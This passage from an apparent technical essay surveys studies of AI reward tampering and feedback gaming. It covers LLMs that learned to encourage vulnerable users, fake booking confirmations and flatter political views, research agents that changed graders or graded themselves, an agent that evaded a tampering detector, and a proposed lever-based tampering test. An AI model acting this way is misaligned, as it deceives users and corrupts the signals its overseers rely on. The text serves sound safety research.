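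Fixing the label early prevents the assistant from influencing it, but also prevents the label from reflecting a user's good reason to change their mind. Suppose a user asks for a flight on Friday, the assistant can't book one, and it persuades the user to take a train. A model that reads the whole conversation might infer that the user wanted a train and count this as a success. A model that reads only the opening message would count it as a failure. That is correct if the assistant invented a reason to avoid flying, but wrong if a storm had grounded all flights and the assistant gave honest advice.

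The path can also span several conversations. An assistant that shapes a user's tastes in one conversation changes the message that opens a later one. Training on long-term satisfaction or retention would give the assistant credit for that later effect, while training on each conversation separately does not.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model with user approval as the reward. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, talk to simulated users, with language models supplying the feedback. After each round, they trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies from the highest-rated conversations more likely and replies from the lowest-rated ones less likely. The conversations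 began from 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of situation.

| Situation | What tends to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage the user |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Advice that leads the user to try it | To leave out the risks |
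| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Users in a therapy-style chat are unlikely to all reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users gave exploitable feedback, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

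Such a small minority is enough because the model can earn higher ratings from those users without lowering anyone else's. Suppose most users rate good advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0, while the exploitable 2% rate good advice at 0.3 and encouragement at 1. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.790. A model that encourages only the exploitable users, and gives everyone else good advice, averages 0.804. With fewer exploitable users, this small gain would shrink and the model would learn more slowly, but the incentive would remain.

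An assistance game also rewards an assistant for inferring things about a user from small cues, but there the assistant uses what it infers to serve the user's goal, whereas in this experiment it uses it to raise the rating.

Of two countermeasures, mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats, even at 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful worked better in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

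Williams and colleagues call these behaviours "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a user, such as changes in preferences. In the terms used for the diamond grid, a false booking confirmation is closer to input tampering, because it falsifies the information the user bases the rating on. Agreeing with a user's politics is gaming, because the user sees the reply as it is and likes it.

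All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They describe the feedback in the risky-advice task as unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training over longer ones was unstable. The experiment is good evidence that training can find and exploit a flaw in user feedback, but it provides little information about how often real users give flawed feedback.

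### Simulated users that give ratings

A simulated user can supply the reward as well as the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that privately assess each reply before writing the user's next message. The assessment includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example assessments based on real ChatGPT conversations.

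On 909 conversations that real people had rated, the smallest simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the human ones. A model of the same size without the simulator's training reached 0.24. Naous and colleagues then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to maximise the simulator's average rating over a conversation. The share of task requirements the assistant satisfied rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with a separate judge needed more than twice as much computation and gave 41.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

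The simulator receives a description of the user's intent, so this system has a label for θ. But the reward is the simulated user's opinion of the assistant, which Naous and colleagues deliberately limit to things a user could notice. This makes the simulation more realistic, and it also means that a convincing false report of a booking could earn a 5, as it might from a real person.

The assistant can't change the simulator's weights, so reward-function tampering is impossible. But its messages are the input to the rating, so input tampering is still possible. The final test used a checklist to score replies to written tasks and didn't measure whether the assistant had become less honest.

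A developer could keep the realistic ratings without using them as the reward. The assistant would treat them as evidence about θ, and the reward would depend on the recorded intent and the actual outcome, such as whether the booking exists.

### Online learning from the shared reward

In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant learns from the true shared reward as it plays but doesn't find out what its other options would have earned (bandit feedback). The human sees θ, so they can work out the reward for every option.

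The assistant doesn't need a belief about θ or a model of the human. It can use any general-purpose learning algorithm that adapts well enough when the best response occasionally changes. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

This is ordinary reward optimisation by the assistant. It is safe within the model because the reward is a fixed function of θ and the two actions, so the assistant can't corrupt it. The assistant can't influence the goals either, because their sequence is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits if later goals can depend on earlier rounds.

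With a real person, somebody would have to report the reward. Suppose the assistant can respond to a request in two ways. The first response is worth 0.6, and users report 0.6. The second is worth 0.4, but users report 0.9 because it makes a good impression. An algorithm that learns well from reports will settle on the second response and lose 0.2 of real value in every round. The guarantee would still hold, but it would apply to the reported reward rather than the real value.

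### CodeAssist

*Introducing CodeAssist* presents a coding tool from the company Gensyn as an early demo of assistance games. While a user solves a programming exercise, a fixed language model writes code into the editor. A second, trainable model decides when and how to help, and learns from each recorded session after it ends.

The reward comes from the user's edits. According to Gensyn's *Using CodeAssist*, code earns a positive reward if the user leaves it alone, a moderate reward if the user edits it after a short delay, a mild penalty if the user works around it and then deletes it, and a harsh penalty if the user deletes it at once.

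Gensyn argues that learning from edits avoids the potentially deceptive feedback of manual annotation. Edits do have an advantage over ratings, because a programmer might rate a bad suggestion highly to be polite but is unlikely to keep it in a program. But the assistant's actions still affect the feedback. Under this scheme, an obvious mistake that the user deletes immediately is penalized more than a subtle one that the user works around for several minutes, so the assistant could gain by making its mistakes harder to see.

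The guide also advises users not to delete every suggestion immediately, even wrong ones, because doing so would make the assistant passive. Users thus have to teach deliberately, like the human who makes one paperclip and one staple. But the robot in the paperclip game treats the human's choice as evidence about a goal, whereas CodeAssist turns the user's reaction into a reward. Neither the announcement nor the guide mentions a belief over possible goals. Elsewhere, Gensyn calls the approach "assistance learning" and describes it as a branch of reinforcement learning, which fits the documented training signal better than "assistance game" does.

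The trainable model doesn't write the code, so it has little scope for elaborate manipulation. CodeAssist already runs each solution against a fixed set of tests. A version closer to an assistance game could use the test results as part of the reward and treat deletions as evidence about what the user wants.

### Decoupled approval

Some methods leave the assistant able to influence its feedback but try to stop training from reinforcing that influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor scores. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor how good the other, $k$, would be. Training then adjusts the probability of $k$ in proportion to the score.

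Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of $k$, and suppose that tampering adds an amount $c$ to whatever score the agent receives. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ depends on the action taken, which is independent of $k$, and because the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is zero.

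For example, suppose working should score 1 and tampering should score 0, but tampering adds 10 to any score the agent receives. The agent currently works half the time and tampers the other half.

| What the supervisor scores | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent takes | 1 | 10 |
| An independent query | 6 | 5 |
| An independent query, if tampering inflates only its own score | 1 | 5 |

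With independent queries, tampering raises both scores by 5 on average, so working still scores higher. The action in the last row violates the assumption behind the proof. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". An example would be a message that persuades users to approve of persuasive messages.

They suggest that the method may still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions, and the example supports this. If the agent tampers only 5% of the time, the average score for tampering falls to 0.5, below the 1 for working, so training makes tampering even rarer. The two scores are equal when the agent tampers 10% of the time, and above that rate training makes tampering more common.

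They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
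| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An approval score already includes an action's long-term effects, so the agent maximises only its next score and has no reason to create opportunities to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent whose reward was out of reach. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks too little at a time for it to register. The approval and decoupled rows show the policy-gradient versions. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

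The approval scores in this experiment came from a network trained on the true reward. A human supervisor would instead have to predict the long-term effects of actions that the agent never takes. In a chat, the assistant would send one reply while a rater scored another. This would stop a reply from improving its own score by putting the rater in a good mood. It wouldn't stop the false booking confirmation, because a rater who can't check the booking would find the reply just as good whether or not the assistant sent it.

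Uesato and colleagues note that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to keep its feedback reliable, but requires the agent to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Decoupled approval does not need these estimates and fits easily into standard training, though it depends on a supervisor who already gives accurate approval.

### Counterfactual labels

A counterfactual reward function is one way to handle the traveller who switches from a flight to a train. The label would be the goal the user would have had after talking to a fixed, harmless assistant. If a storm had grounded all flights, that assistant would also have said so, and the label would be a train. If the user switched only because the trained assistant discouraged them, the label would still be a flight.

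Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, an agent with such a reward has only one possible reason to influence the actual reward function, which is to learn more about the counterfactual one. The designer also doesn't have to write down how a manipulated user behaves, because the agent can learn from data how users arrive at their goals, as long as the same causal mechanisms operate in the real and counterfactual cases.

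A developer could approximate this by randomly assigning some users to the fixed assistant and training a model to predict their final goals from their opening messages. The trained assistant takes no part in those conversations, so it can't influence the labels. But the predictions would often be wrong for individual users, and they would miss anything a user learned only from the better assistant. The developer would also need to decide what counts as a harmless assistant, and a judge would still have to determine whether the user got the flight.

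### Empowerment without a goal

The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues avoids the question of labels by learning from programs that people have already written. Training picks a random point in a program and teaches the assistant to continue with the text the person actually wrote, up to the point where it becomes hard to predict. If $\hat\pi$ is the probability a language model gives to the next $i$ tokens (words or parts of words), the assistant learns the longest continuation for which

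$$-\log \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold corresponds to a joint probability of 0.5. The first three tokens have a joint probability of 0.77, and the fourth lowers it to 0.23, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The idea is that predictable text involves no real decision, so writing it brings the programmer to the next decision sooner.

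People wrote the training programs without using this assistant, so its actions can't affect the training signal. It also receives no reward for accepted suggestions. Still, programmers in the user study accepted its suggestions 31% more often than the baseline's and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

The method gives up much of what an assistance game offers, because the assistant forms no belief about what the programmer wants and so has no incentive to ask a question or look for a bug the programmer would care about. Predictable text can also be wrong, as when many programs contain the same mistake. The separation between action and signal lasts only while the training text comes from people working without the assistant. If developers later train on programs written with its help, its earlier suggestions will influence which continuations count as predictable.

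## Testing whether a trained assistant tampers

Training may produce a network that aims at something else even when the developer gives the assistant the right reward, correct labels and an accurate model of the human. The arguments about incentives concern an agent that scores plans and picks the best one. A trained network outputs the actions that training made likely, and in a new situation these may differ from what a planner with the right objective would choose.

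AssistanceZero's policy head alone built 27.3% of the house, as much as with search, so a developer could remove the search, the goal head and the value head before release without losing helpfulness. The released program would then compute no explicit belief about θ and no expected reward.

The network may still keep something like a belief in its memory, since the version that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without memory built nothing useful (−0.6% of the house). That version could still see every block and which player had last changed each cell, so the assistant seems to need information about how the game unfolded. But removing memory also weakened the goal head and the search that the policy head learned from. The test therefore doesn't show what the policy head itself tracks, or whether it follows Bayes' rule.

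### Goal misgeneralisation

A network can learn an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its title term by three conditions. In the new situation, the network can still do the intended task, its behaviour doesn't fit that task, and its behaviour fits some other task. This excludes networks that simply break. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from gaming a badly written reward, because it can happen even when the training reward is entirely correct.

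Their main example resembles an assistant that learns from a person. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, and its reward depended only on visiting the right spheres. In training, a partner sometimes visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot, which counts as an ordinary failure because it no longer pursued anything.

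A Minecraft assistant could make the same mistake. As long as the simulated human always builds θ, an assistant that tries to reduce the distance to θ will act nearly the same as one that extends whatever the human is building. Their actions will differ if something causes the human to build a house other than θ.

The habit of asking questions can misgeneralise too. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, it often still asked a question, such as what 6 was in 6 + 2, even though the instructions said to give the answer once all the values were known. So an assistant may ask many questions without trying to resolve uncertainty about θ.

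More varied training helps if it covers the right situations, but developers can't anticipate every situation. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but one trained on 100-step episodes did not. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

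Tampering fits this pattern. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a network that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the network might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different labels to code written to fool the engineer. Similarly, "finish the house" and "raise the recorded reward" are equivalent aims while the record is accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an agent with the second aim to a bear that receives fish from a trainer and behaves quite differently once it can take the fish itself.

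The aim a network acquires can depend on its whole training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained many of them to reach a second object. They then offered each agent pairs of objects. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training had not covered. Preferences from the first stage of training often remained after the second.

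This result comes from small agents in mazes, but something similar could happen with language models. If a developer trains a model with RLHF and then in an assistance game, the resulting assistant may still have approval as a goal.

### Experiments with agents that could tamper

The simplest way to find out whether an agent tampers is to give it the opportunity. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) did this by building *REALab*, the 3D world that Uesato and colleagues used to test decoupled approval. It has no separate reward channel, so the agent reads its reward from two movable blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts all later readings.

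The designers score each agent on the true reward, which the agent never needs to see. They also compare the number written to the blocks with the number read back. Neither measure is enough alone, because an agent with a low true reward may have tampered or may never have learned to navigate, and an agent with no reason to tamper can still knock the blocks over. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every design with a baseline agent.

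Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the two numbers ever differed by more than 10. The standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes, ignoring the apples and going straight to the blocks to carry them off. An agent that learned from a reward it couldn't alter still exceeded the threshold in 6% of episodes. This is a reasonable estimate of how often tampering happens by accident, so a 6% rate in another agent doesn't indicate an incentive to tamper.

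The tampering detector that failed in the same experiments had caught every tampering episode of a standard agent that it hadn't seen before. But the agent trained against the detector tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Counting how often an agent uses a tampering device can also mislead. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave learning agents a reset action that served as a shortcut to their reward. All 20 training runs solved the task without the action, but only 4 of 20 did with it. In the last tenth of training, the agents used the action on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from random choice. They still used it many times per episode, because failing episodes are long. The drop in task performance is therefore better evidence of harm than the number of uses.

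#### Language models

In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported that language models trained to exploit simple flaws in their tasks sometimes went on to rewrite the code that computed their reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It notes that the tampering rate in the 2024 study was below 1% and that retraining did not remove the behaviour. It rates the evidence for reward hacking, which covers both gaming and tampering, as "weakly plausible", because the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions.

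Later research has found higher rates of reward hacking, but mostly gaming rather than tampering. In Çağatan and Zhao's tomato-watering gridworld, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.26, well above its hidden score, but an agent that fully used the bucket would have observed about 55, so the model probably found the exploit by accident or used it only in part. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and hidden scores were both 5.01, and it showed no sign of tampering.

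They also trained four smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in other gridworlds. Before training, these models scored poorly and had no gap between observed and hidden reward. After training in the boat race, the two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In another gridworld, where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

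This training shows that ordinary reward optimisation can produce gaming. It did not include the tomato world, so it is unknown whether such optimisation would also teach these models to use the bucket.

Good scores can also be accidental. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

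Agents have more opportunities to tamper in working software. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks with a pass threshold and did not mention cheating. The models exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrower programming tasks. Every model did so on at least three tasks. In one task, every model that attempted it wrote its own evaluation and graded itself.

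The researchers logged whether an agent read hidden labels, changed the grader or wrote in a fixed answer. Their total combines such tampering with milder exploits, so it doesn't show how often agents tampered. In the 51 runs where they could identify the first sign of an exploit, the median first sign came 71% of the way through the run, which suggests that short tests will miss many cases.

None of these agents solves an assistance game. They pursue a known score or pass threshold and don't act on a belief about a hidden θ.

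Nobody appears to have published a tampering test of an assistance-game solver, although Kumar and colleagues hoped that others would test cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in REALab. The closest experiment on an assistance game is the product-choice simulation of Emmons and colleagues, which calculates when hiding products benefits the human. It involves no trained network or recorded reward.

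### A proposed test with three levers

The Minecraft game could be used for this test if it included something for the assistant to tamper with. Nobody has run the test proposed below, and its predictions are inferences from AssistanceZero's published equations.

The goal houses always leave a one-block gap on every side, so levers can stand there without obstructing the building. The assistant pulls a lever by standing next to it and using a new action. The simulator computes the true reward $r_t$ from protected copies of θ and the real blocks. It also writes a recorded reward $\tilde r_t$ to a log. The two rewards are equal until the assistant pulls a lever.

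Each training run would include one working lever and one dummy lever that does nothing. An assistant with nothing useful to do may pull either, because pulling a lever is no worse for it than standing still. The difference in how often it pulls the two levers would measure how strongly it is drawn to tampering.

Four systems would take part:

- an exact solver, on a small version of the game with a handful of houses;
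- AssistanceZero trained on the true reward;
- AssistanceZero trained on the recorded reward;
- PPO trained on the recorded reward.

#### The reward lever

The first lever changes only the log. Each pull adds 1 to the recorded reward on each of the next ten steps, and repeated pulls add up:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + (\text{number of pulls in the previous ten steps}).$$

With AssistanceZero's discount factor of 0.95, one pull is worth

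$$0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{10} \approx 7.6,$$

while a correct block is worth 1. An assistant that maximises the recorded reward should stay at the lever and stop building.

The exact solver gains nothing from this lever, because the log doesn't enter $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. AssistanceZero trained on the true reward should ignore it too, since neither its planner's reward formula nor the targets for its value head include the bonus.

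The delay in the bonus matters when AssistanceZero is trained on the recorded reward, because that reward affects its planner only through the value head, which learns to predict future returns. The planner estimates the reward of each imagined step from the goal head, which predicts blocks and has no information about the log. After a pull, the value head should predict about 8 more than before, so the search should come to favour pulling.

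If the lever gave its whole bonus at the moment of the pull, the search would miss it. The planner's formula would assign the pull a reward of zero, and there would be no later gain for the value head to predict. PPO learns directly from the rewards it collects, so it should find the bonus whether it comes immediately or later.

Comparing immediate and delayed bonuses would show whether AssistanceZero's planner accidentally gives some protection against tampering. A developer could remove that protection by adding a head that predicts the recorded reward and using its predictions in the search.

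PPO may learn to use this lever more readily than it learns to build, because the bonus is free of the uncertainty about the house that made the building reward so noisy. Without changes to its reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' PPO assistant mostly moved around, did nothing, or placed and broke the same block repeatedly.

#### The blueprint lever

The second lever changes the blueprint shown to the simulated human to a plain cabin, which is the same every time. The human then builds the cabin, but the protected copy of θ still contains the original house.

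In the two runs on the true reward, the simulator still uses θ for rewards and for the goal head's labels. Pulling the lever makes a helpful human place wrong blocks, so both the exact solver and AssistanceZero should avoid it.

In the runs on the recorded reward, both the rewards and the labels come from the displayed blueprint. This imitates a developer who records what the user seems to want at the end of a conversation. The assistant can earn more reward by making the goal easier. When it is 70% sure of a block in the original house, placing that block has an expected reward of 0.4. After the swap, it knows every block of the cabin, and each correct one earns 1. Ignoring the discount, twenty blocks earn 20 instead of an expected 8.

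PPO should benefit most from the swap, because it failed only when the goal was hidden, and this lever removes that difficulty.

To keep the result easy to interpret, the swap itself should earn nothing, so that any gain comes from later building. The lever should also work only once per game; otherwise the assistant could switch between two houses and collect reward for each rebuild.

The experimenter can also test for goal misgeneralisation by pulling the same lever halfway through a game, while the assistant can see its position. An assistant that aims at θ should keep building the original house, as far as it knows the design, while one that learned to extend whatever the human is building will help with the cabin. The test is fair only if the assistant saw the lever work during training, because following the human is a sensible response to an unexplained change.

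#### The view lever

The third lever replaces the assistant's view with a private copy of the bare building site. Blocks the assistant places appear in the copy and change nothing in the real world. Pulling the lever again clears the copy.

The copy has to be bare because the reward counts progress, and a view of a finished house would leave nothing to earn. On a bare site, the assistant can rebuild the parts it is confident about and collect reward for them again if the reward is recorded from its view. Both systems trained on the recorded reward therefore have an incentive to pull this lever, although PPO may gain little because it is confident about few blocks.

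An exact solver keeps separate track of the real blocks and the picture in front of it, so the lever only costs it information.

For AssistanceZero trained on the true reward, this is the hardest of the three levers to predict. Its planner applies the reward formula to the grid it sees. The test would have to give the search that view rather than the real grid, or the lever would have no effect on it. Suppose the only useful blocks left are ones the assistant is 70% sure of, and the search looks two steps ahead. Leaving aside the value head's estimate of what follows, it compares

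$$\text{two uncertain blocks: } 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.78,$$

$$\text{pull, then rebuild a known block: } 0 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95.$$

The second plan looks better but achieves nothing. The value head should lower its score, because true returns fall when the assistant works on a copy. Whether this is enough to reject the plan depends on how far the search looks ahead and how well the value head has learned. If the assistant pulls the lever, it will have tampered with its own input even though its reward and its belief about θ are correct.

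The table summarises the predictions for systems that trained with working levers.

| System | Reward lever | Blueprint lever | View lever | Real house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | No more than the dummy | Avoids it | Avoids it | Built as usual |
| AssistanceZero, true reward | No more than the dummy | Avoids it | Uncertain | Built as usual unless it uses the view lever |
| AssistanceZero, recorded reward | Pulls repeatedly | Pulls once, builds the cabin | Pulls repeatedly | Neglected |
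| PPO, recorded reward | Pulls repeatedly | Pulls once, builds the cabin | May pull | Neglected |

#### Jammed levers

A second version of the test would keep all the levers jammed until training ended. The recorded and true rewards would then be equal at every training step, so the two AssistanceZero runs would differ only by chance, and the network could not learn from its data which reward it was meant to pursue.

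This version tests generalisation. The search computes the next grid from the rules of the game, so it could predict how a released lever affects the view or the blueprint, even if the assistant had never pulled it. The policy head can't do this and would probably use the levers at random. A low rate of pulling would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant has a good aim, because the network might not have learned what the levers do.

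#### Measurements

Several measurements together would distinguish the likely explanations:

- **True and recorded return.** A high recorded return with a low true return means that tampering paid. If both are low, the assistant may just be incompetent.
- **Pulls of the working lever, the dummy lever and a random policy.** An assistant that uses both levers equally has shown no interest in the effect of either.
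- **Building with the levers removed.** An assistant that builds well without levers and badly with them has kept its skill and is applying it to something else.
- **Progress on the rival aim.** For the blueprint lever, this is the share of the cabin that the assistant builds.
- **Pulls with and without search.** If the pulling stops when the developer turns off the search, the planner caused it. If it continues, the policy head has learned it.
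- **The value head's prediction after a pull.** If the value head, trained on true returns, predicts an improvement that never comes, the fault lies in its estimate.

The fourth measurement follows *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which scores agents on both the true goal and a suspected wrong goal that is not used in training. In one of its games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. In levels that separate the two goals, the mouse can reach at most three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys has probably come to value keys for their own sake.

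Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated most of their assistants over 1,000 games, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points at a pull rate of 6%. Differences between training runs may matter more. The tampering rate of Uesato and colleagues' standard agents varied by 20% across three runs, so each system would need several training runs. The games should also run to their full 1,500 steps, in case assistants turn to the levers only after they finish the easy building, as the research agents turned to exploits late in their runs.

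To test whether uncertainty about θ contributes to the protection, one more control would use an AssistanceZero assistant that can see the blueprint from the start and trains on the true reward. If this assistant ignores the reward lever as reliably as the one that has to infer the house, the uncertainty contributes nothing.
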